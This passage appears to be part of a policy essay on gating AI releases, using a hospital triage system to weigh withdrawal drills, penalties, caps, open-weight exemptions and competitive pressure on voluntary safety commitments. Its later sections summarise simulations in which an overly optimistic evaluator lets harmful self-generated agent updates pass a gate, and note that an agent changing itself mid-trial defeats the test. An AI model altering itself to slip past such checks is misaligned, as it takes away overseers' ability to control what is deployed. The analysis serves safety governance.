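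A short drill can also make the damage look worse than it would be. Some of the South Korean participants turned to colleagues for help and found them more useful than the software. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italy's ban affected inexperienced programmers less after two working days, perhaps partly because people found ways round it. Nurses who are slow on the first morning may be much faster by the third week. A one-day drill can't show whether the backlog will outweigh people's adaptation, so at least one drill should last for weeks, though even that would reveal little about skills that fade over years.

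### What drills cost, and who bears the harm

Four one-day drills a year take away

4 ÷ 365 = 1.1%

of a year's service, before any harm from the interruption. If a sound system is worth 10 a year, as in the earlier example of option value, this comes to 0.11, whereas the ability to withdraw the system was worth 7. A longer drill need not cost much more. Removing the system from all six departments for four days uses up 24 department-days, and removing it from one department for 30 days uses up 30, or 1.4% of the network's year.

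Organising the drills may cost more than the lost service. Google's drills occupy hundreds of staff for several days and have caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

In an emergency department, the harm falls on patients. Oh and colleagues' participants volunteered, knew what would happen and could quit at any time, and a university ethics board had approved the study. A patient who arrives with chest pain on the day of a drill can't choose whether to take part, and the drill helps people who will need the nurses later rather than him.

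The harm could easily exceed the benefit. Suppose that a department sees 33 urgent patients a day. With the system, staff rate 6% of them too low. Without it, they now rate 10% too low. Four drills would then add

4 × 33 × 0.04 = 5.3 misjudged patients a year.

Suppose also that the department has a 10% chance each year of losing the system for a month, and that practice in drills would lower the nurses' error rate by 3 points during that month. On average, the drills would spare

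0.1 × 30 × 33 × 0.03 = 3 patients a year

from being misjudged, so they would do more harm than good.

The network can change this by keeping the software running but hiding its score from the nurse. The nurse ranks the patient, and a doctor who can see the score steps in if the software rates the patient as much more urgent. If this catches half the extra errors, the drills cause 2.6 patient misjudgments a year and prevent 3. The observers can still use the nurse's original ranking as the test result. But nurses may take less care if they know that someone is checking, so the test could underestimate their ability.

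The network could run its first drill with recorded cases and actors instead of real patients. This is much safer but less realistic, a problem Google also has with its test environments. The next drill could involve real patients at a quiet time with extra staff, and a later one could take place on an ordinary night. An ethics committee should approve the plan, which should say when to stop, for example once an urgent patient has waited 10 minutes. An ambulance service could take its software away from one dispatcher in four and let the others take the delayed calls. That wouldn't show what happens when every dispatcher loses it, but a total failure is probably too dangerous to rehearse on real calls.

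Some doctors will object to any drill that makes care worse, even for an hour. But if the network never holds one, patients will first depend on out-of-practice nurses on the day the system fails, when there are no extra staff and nobody is checking the nurses' work. If a department relies on the system so heavily that even a protected drill would be unsafe, the gate's designer already knows that the department can't work safely without it.

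### Making neglect cost more than upkeep

Drills reveal a weak fallback only if someone holds them, and a developer may save a lot of money by letting the fallback decline. Suppose it saves $20 million. An inspector discovers the neglect with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money will maintain the fallback if

p × F > $20 million

If the inspector finds neglect 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed $200 million. At 50%, it must exceed $40 million. These figures assume that the developer keeps its savings when caught. If it also has to spend the $20 million on restoring the fallback, the minimum penalties fall to $180 million and $20 million.

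Very large penalties work badly against small companies. A developer with $50 million can't pay $200 million, so the threat of losing everything deters it only if the inspector finds neglect more than 40% of the time. Inspecting more often has limited value. If each inspection had an independent 10% chance of finding the neglect, it would take seven to raise the overall chance above 50%. Seven inspectors reading the same rollback plan would not be independent, because they might all miss the same thing. An unannounced drill would be far more likely to reveal that the manual triage team doesn't exist.

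A cash bond addresses the problem of companies that can't pay, but it doesn't help the inspector find neglect, and it ties up capital. If the developer borrows at 5% and the deposit earns nothing, a $200 million bond costs it $10 million a year and a $40 million bond costs $2 million. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would allow the smaller bond and save $8 million a year, some of which could pay for drills.

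Bonds can also compensate users. If the triage company went bankrupt, the hospital could draw on the bond for agency nurses and overtime. The drills would help set the amount, since they show how much extra staff time a department needs. But money can't produce nurses with recent practice overnight, and a bond from the developer gives the hospital no reason to maintain its own fallback. The bond could therefore pay the hospital only if it had kept up its practice shifts.

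Someone independent also has to run or check the drills. Auditors could do this, but if the developer hires them, they may lose next year's contract if their report is harsh. Suppose an auditor finds half of all neglect but reports only half of what it finds. The chance that neglect is reported is then 25%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from $40 million to $80 million. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers and have a different team repeat some of the drills. This would make the auditors less dependent on any one company, but no less dependent on the industry.

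Publishing the results is cheaper than bonds or audits, and it would let hospitals compare products before they buy. The record has to include the drills that organisers stopped early and the departments that opted out. Some details may need to stay private until the hospital has fixed the fault, because an attacker could use a public report that one department can't work without its software.

Publicity and penalties can also discourage honest testing. *Weathering the Unexpected* says that after a failed drill, people should focus on fixing the fault rather than reprimanding anyone. If a bad result could cost $40 million, the staff who help plan the drill would have a strong reason to make it easy. The penalty should therefore be for hiding neglect or refusing to fix it. If a developer reports a weak fallback before an inspector finds it, the developer could pay only for the repair and whatever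 it saved by delaying, so that it would not profit from waiting to report.

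## Choosing the threshold and what happens when a release fails

Besides penalties for developers who neglect the fallback or hide its condition, a gate needs a rule for what happens to a release that fails. Suppose the pilot shows that nurses who lose the triage system rate 10% of urgent patients too low, up from 8%. A regulator could bar the other five departments from adopting the system, allow it in one more of them, ask the developer to justify going ahead, or only publish the figure. The best choice depends on how often the gate is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

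### Two kinds of mistake

Take 100 releases, of which 10 would later need withdrawal and prove hard to undo. The gate flags 70% of these bad releases, but it also flags 20% of the 90 good ones by mistake:

0.7 × 10 = 7 bad releases caught, and 3 missed

0.2 × 90 = 18 good releases wrongly flagged

Only 7 of the 25 flagged releases, or 28%, are bad. If the regulator bans all 25, it prevents 7 bad releases and loses 18 good ones, so the ban pays only if

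7 × loss from a bad release > 18 × gain from a good one

For the gate to be worth using, the harm from a bad release must therefore be more than 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, times the benefit of a good one. The 3 missed releases don't affect this calculation because they go ahead with or without the gate.

The result depends heavily on how common bad releases are. If only 2 in 100 were bad, the same gate would catch 1.4 and wrongly flag 19.6, so the ban would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad release were more than 14 times the benefit of a good one. If 30 in 100 were bad, the harm would only need to exceed two-thirds of the benefit. A ban makes the true rate hard to learn from experience, because nobody finds out how the banned releases would have turned out. To help estimate it, a regulator could allow a few flagged releases, chosen by lottery from those that couldn't do much damage.

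Moving the threshold changes both error rates. All the figures are invented, and the middle row of the table is the gate described above. The lenient gate catches 50% of bad releases and flags 5% of good ones, while the strict gate catches 90% of bad releases and flags 50% of good ones. The last three columns give the net gain from banning everything flagged, counting the gain from one good release as 1.

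| Threshold | Bad releases caught | Good releases flagged | Net gain if a bad release costs 5 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 45.5 | 95.5 |
| Middle | 7 | 18 | 17 | 52 | 122 |
| Strict | 9 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 135 |

If a bad release does as much harm as losing 5 good ones, the middle threshold is better than no gate, but the lenient one is better still. Tightening the threshold from lenient to middle catches 2 more bad releases and loses 13.5 more good ones. That is 6.75 good releases lost for each extra bad one caught, which is more than the 5 that would justify it. A regulator who checked only whether the middle threshold was better than no gate would set the threshold too high.

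### Bans, caps, explanations and publication

A ban gives the developer the strongest reason to repair a weak fallback before applying, and it protects patients who never agreed to take part in a trial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would allow bans on the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for the law, including risk assessments and independent testing. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), regulators could block commercial releases, and even training and internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable.

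A developer can evade a ban by calling the release something else. All six departments could be using the triage system in an "extended pilot" that never ends, so the rules should define a release by the number of people it affects. Others can abuse a ban. A large company that can afford two years of pilots might lobby for a threshold that its smaller rivals can't meet, and a government might fail a product because of an unrelated quarrel with its maker. An assessor may also be reluctant to fail a borderline product if they know that failing it would ruin the developer.

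A cap on users looks like a natural compromise, but by itself it doesn't improve the odds. Suppose the regulator limits flagged releases to 20% of their users. If harm and benefit both scale with use, the cap avoids 80% of the harm from 7 bad releases and gives up 80% of the benefit from 18 good ones:

(0.8 × 18) ÷ (0.8 × 7) = 14.4 ÷ 5.6 = 2.6

The cap pays in exactly the same cases as the ban, and achieves 80% as much.

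The cap works better if people use it to learn which releases are bad. Suppose everyone knows this by the end of the first quarter of a product's life, and the regulator then withdraws the bad releases and lifts the cap on the rest. The 18 good releases lose 80% of their benefit for a quarter of the time, which adds up to the full benefit of 18 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 3.6 releases. The 7 bad ones do only 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of their harm, which avoids the full harm of 7 × 0.95 = 6.65 releases. The cap is then worthwhile if the harm from a bad release is more than 0.54 times the benefit from a good one. If nobody learns which releases are bad and the regulator lifts every cap, that figure goes back to 2.6.

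A cap also does better if harm grows faster than use. For example, nurses from the other five departments can help if one loses the triage system, but not if all six lose it. If harm grew with the square of use, 20% of users would suffer 4% of the harm, and the cap would be worthwhile from a ratio of about 2.1. A full ban would beat the cap only above about 12.9, because it would give up the last 20% of the benefit to avoid the last 4% of the harm. But a cap on users would achieve very little if a few criminals with access to a model could do most of the damage.

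Regulators can limit what an AI agent does during a trial, as well as how many people use it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests limits on the tools an agent may use, the data it may reach, the number of actions it may take and how long it may run. Someone needs the authority to stop the trial. The agent must also not change itself during the trial, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the test.

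Developers could get around a cap on users by counting each hospital network as one user, or by selling the same product under two names. They could also fill the permitted places with the hospitals most likely to do well. A regulator could misuse a cap by leaving it in place indefinitely, because extending a limit attracts less criticism than approving a product or banning it. Every cap should therefore have an end date and a stated condition for lifting it.

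Under a duty to justify, a developer whose release fails can explain the result, for example by showing that two newly hired nurses made most of the extra errors. Suppose reviewers accept the explanations for 15 of the 18 good releases and 2 of the 7 bad ones. They then stop 5 bad releases and 3 good ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad release is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a good one. But if the reviewers respond only to good writing and accept half of each group, the harm must again be more than 2.6 times the benefit.

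Developers would soon have stock explanations for every product. They might also argue that a rival is about to release something similar, which is often true but would excuse almost any release. Reviewers can also abuse the process by asking for more evidence until the developer gives up.

Existing arrangements of this kind are weak. Anthropic recommends requiring the whole industry, at certain levels of capability, to give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't commit to doing so unilaterally or unconditionally, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an American executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Classified tests determine which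 models it covers.

Requiring only publication is the least burdensome consequence for a developer, and it can't block a useful product. Anthropic already publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one from February 2026, to develop an in-house method that finds ways round its safeguards as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reported reaching this goal in October, almost three months early. But it chooses its own goals and can change them, provided it records the change. A developer that had to publish its reversibility figures could bury a bad one in a long report, or release it just after the hospitals had signed their contracts.

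If 30% of buyers refuse a flagged product, publication has the same effect as a cap at 70% of users, and the break-even ratio is still 2.6. The real effect may be worse, because hospitals that read such reports are probably the ones that also keep their nurses in practice. The hospitals that buy the product anyway may therefore be the least able to manage without it.

### What optimistic evaluators do to a gate

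The error rates in the example were fixed, but in practice they depend on who does the measuring. Lonkar simulated this for AI agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory and tools, where a gate determines which changes become permanent.

Each simulated campaign had ten updates, and each update was equally likely to be useful or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful updates raised performance by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. To pass, an update had to raise performance by at least 0.05 without damaging a second, protected ability. But the gate used only an evaluator's scores, and Lonkar varied how much the evaluator overrated the updates.

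The simpler of two gates allowed for random error in the scores but not for an evaluator that was too optimistic. When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, a harmful update that lowered performance by 0.10 appeared to raise it by 0.15 and passed easily. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably contained no harmful updates, since each campaign had ten updates, each with an even chance of being harmful, and about one such campaign in 1,024 would have none. Raising the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 observations made no difference, because more data reduces random error but not the evaluator's optimism. Overrating updates by 0.10 did no damage, because it made the harmful ones appear to have no effect rather than a positive one.

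The stricter gate also checked the evaluator against a trusted reference procedure, using a separate sample for each update. It subtracted any overestimate it found and a further margin for uncertainty. It accepted no harmful updates in any of nine conditions, but with 5,000 observations in each sample it passed only 52.6% to 76.2% of the useful ones. By the tenth update of a campaign, the combined margin for uncertainty was about 0.18, so a true gain of 0.25 counted as about 0.07, and sampling error could easily push it below 0.05. With 20,000 or more observations per sample, the gate passed every useful update.

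The stricter gate stopped protecting against harmful updates when the sample used to check the evaluator was unrepresentative. In one test, the evaluator's optimism was 0.05 in the separate sample but 0.25 in reality. Harmful updates then seemed to raise performance by 0.10 even after the correction, and the gate accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 campaigns. The hospital network would make the same mistake if it checked an assessor's grades only in its best department, where there was little to overrate.

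Lonkar, an independent researcher, used invented data and tested no real agent. Lonkar deliberately made the useful and harmful updates very different in effect, but many real updates probably do very little either way, which makes them harder to sort. Under Lonkar's deliberately cautious formula, the stricter gate needs almost 85,000 observations per measure to be reasonably sure of approving the first update when its true effect clears the threshold by 0.1, and about 232,000 for the hundredth. A pilot department with 1,000 urgent patients a month would take about seven years to collect 85,000 observations.

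Without this much evidence, a gate often can't distinguish a good release from a bad one. Lonkar would keep the old version after either an inconclusive result or a failure, but record the two separately. The consequences could also differ. If the triage system's residual effect might be anywhere from 0 to 4 points, a capped trial would provide more data, but a clear 4-point rise would justify a ban.

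To stop developers from passing a large change in small pieces, Lonkar also has the gate compare each update with a fixed earlier version. If that reference version has to change, the new one must first pass a test against the old one, and the permitted losses add up. For example, if an update may lose 3 points and each of two reference changes may lose 2, the total loss can't exceed 7 points unless a test gave a wrong result.

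Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a gate for retrained robot skills and measured its error rates in a simulator. The gate tried the old and new versions 30 times each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. In four runs, the researchers deliberately damaged 12 new versions, and the gate rejected them all. This was nearly certain, because they had set the damage well above 10%. More informatively, the gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions they hadn't damaged, with the rate ranging from 0% to 50% between runs. Some of these versions may really have been worse, because retraining can itself degrade a skill.

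Without the gate, the damaged versions reduced the robot's reward by 14.5% on average, and the loss usually lasted until the next round of training. An automatic rollback caught 9 of the 12 after they were already in use, but missed all three in one run. Catching them before use was therefore safer, though it led to more rejections.

The same robot had a safety shield that blocked dangerous movements. On five of six tasks, the shield removed at least 98% of violations, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. The robot completed none of the tasks with the shield on, though without it the success rate was only 2% on one task and zero on the others. Qin and colleagues point out that their test counted only violations, so it couldn't have detected the failure to complete tasks. Similarly, if a release gate is judged only by the bad releases it lets through, a gate that blocks every release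 gets a perfect score, so the gate's record should also include the good releases it delayed.

### Judging severity together with reversibility

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which releases a regulator should ban. Suppose new hospital software permanently changes the layout of a screen, and nurses waste a second per patient, or about 17 minutes a day across 1,000 patients. Another program, which calculates drug doses, can be switched off within a minute, but a fault could kill ten patients before anyone notices it. A gate that scored only how hard each change was to undo would block the new screen and approve the dosing program.

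Severity should therefore affect the threshold. If the harm from a bad bed-booking tool is 5 times the benefit from a good one, the lenient gate in the earlier table is best. For a triage system with a ratio of 20, the strict gate is best, even though it blocks half of all good releases. Lonkar proposes sorting updates by risk level before testing them. Otherwise a developer whose product did badly could argue afterwards that it belonged in the harmless category.

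An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose a system makes care slightly better for 9,999 patients, by 0.01 on a scale where a death counts as −1, and kills one:

(9,999 × 0.01 − 1) ÷ 10,000 = +0.0099

The average is still close to 0.01. Lonkar recommends setting separate limits for such outcomes, for example on how often they may happen. A hospital would need a very large trial to measure a rate of one in 10,000, so it might have to rely on an argument about how the system could fail and who would notice.

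The choice among the four consequences also depends on how severe the harm could be. Publication may be enough when the worst outcome is a few hours of wasted work. A cap suits serious harm that grows with use and shows up early. If a handful of users could cause a disaster, only a ban on release would prevent it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model. A strict reversibility gate would therefore fail every open-weight release. If 10 in 100 of these releases were bad, a ban would block 10 bad releases and 90 good ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a bad release did more than 9 times as much harm as a good one did good. A bad release might well do that much harm, since nobody could end the harm by withdrawing the model.

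The hospital network has good reasons to want an exemption. If it ran an open-weight triage system on its own computers, it would keep the system even if the developer went bankrupt, tripled the price or received a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5. It could also keep last year's version for as long as it liked. Although publishing the weights is irreversible, the network could still switch off its own copy, so it could measure time to withdraw, fallback capacity and the rest as before.

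According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter in 2026 urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nearly every large technology company signed it, including OpenAI after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. The letter is evidence that its signatories expect to benefit from open models, but it doesn't measure what users gain. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. A count of the hospitals that could not afford, or could not legally use, any alternative to open models would be stronger support for an exemption.

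The argument against exempting models with published weights is that the developer can't recall them. If researchers find after a year that the triage model misreads heart attacks in women, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. People can also remove the model's safeguards, and a cap can't work when nobody knows how many copies exist. A general exemption would also let a developer that expected to fail the test skip it by publishing the weights, then sell installation and support to the same hospitals.

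An exemption is less risky if open models trail closed ones by a long way, because people will already have seen what similar closed models do. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of the gap, but some Chinese models are closed, some open ones come from elsewhere, and Amodei's company competes with all of them. That lag may be long enough to discover a new kind of cyberattack, but it is too short to discover how five years of use affects a nurse. Closed models also wouldn't show what people do with open ones after removing the safeguards.

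A limited exemption could require the developer to offer the model from its own servers first and publish the weights only if the results were good. In the earlier example of option value, a release that nobody could withdraw was worth 10 if the probability of harm was 0.1, but nothing if it was 0.2. A trial that could distinguish between these probabilities would be well worth a delay. The exemption should also exclude models whose misuse could cause a disaster.

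Developers would probably reply that their model adds little to what people can already download. That is fair for any single release, but small increases in danger add up, like the eight small updates to the triage software. The regulator should therefore compare each model with what was available on a fixed date.

### A gate that one developer adopts alone

A developer that holds itself to a gate risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a shift from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

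Anthropic's reason was that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. In return, Anthropic promised to publish its safety plans and have outsiders review its risk reports. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contained no gate before deployment and bound Anthropic to safety only while the company was in the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still had an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

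Anthropic's argument can be right, but it depends on how many customers switch and how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose a developer holds back a flagged system, and rivals win over a share s of the people who would have used it, with systems that do k times as much harm. Holding the system back then increases total harm only if

s × k > 1

If half the users switch, the rival systems have to be more than twice as harmful. If 90% switch, they need to be only about 11% more harmful. In either case the developer loses all its sales, which may influence its decision more than the total harm does.

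Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may do better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even if they would all prefer to slow down together. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) quotes it as saying that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so companies would be tempted to break an agreement in secret. This applies less to a release gate, because a company can hardly sell a triage system to hospitals in secret, but it could secretly use an untested system for its own work.

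Companies have sometimes slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that investors don't always punish restraint, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend, and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

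Amodei called such delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged a competitive cost. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Anthropic chose both the length of its November delay and the standard for ending it. Customers who wanted the model sooner, or critics who wanted a longer pause, had no rule to appeal to.

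Another of Anthropic's plans suggests how much competition weakens a voluntary rule. Amodei wants all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shorter period. The company calls this an experiment, so it may lengthen the wait later.

Amodei thinks good practices can spread through competition too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and it concerns practices that help with recruitment. A gate that keeps a finished product off the market for six months would be much more expensive to copy.

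Buyers can avoid the problem by setting the gate themselves. If the hospital network requires a withdrawal drill from every company that bids for its triage contract, no bidder gains by skipping one. A single network may be too small to persuade a large developer to run the drill, but a national health service, or several networks with the same requirement, would be harder to ignore.
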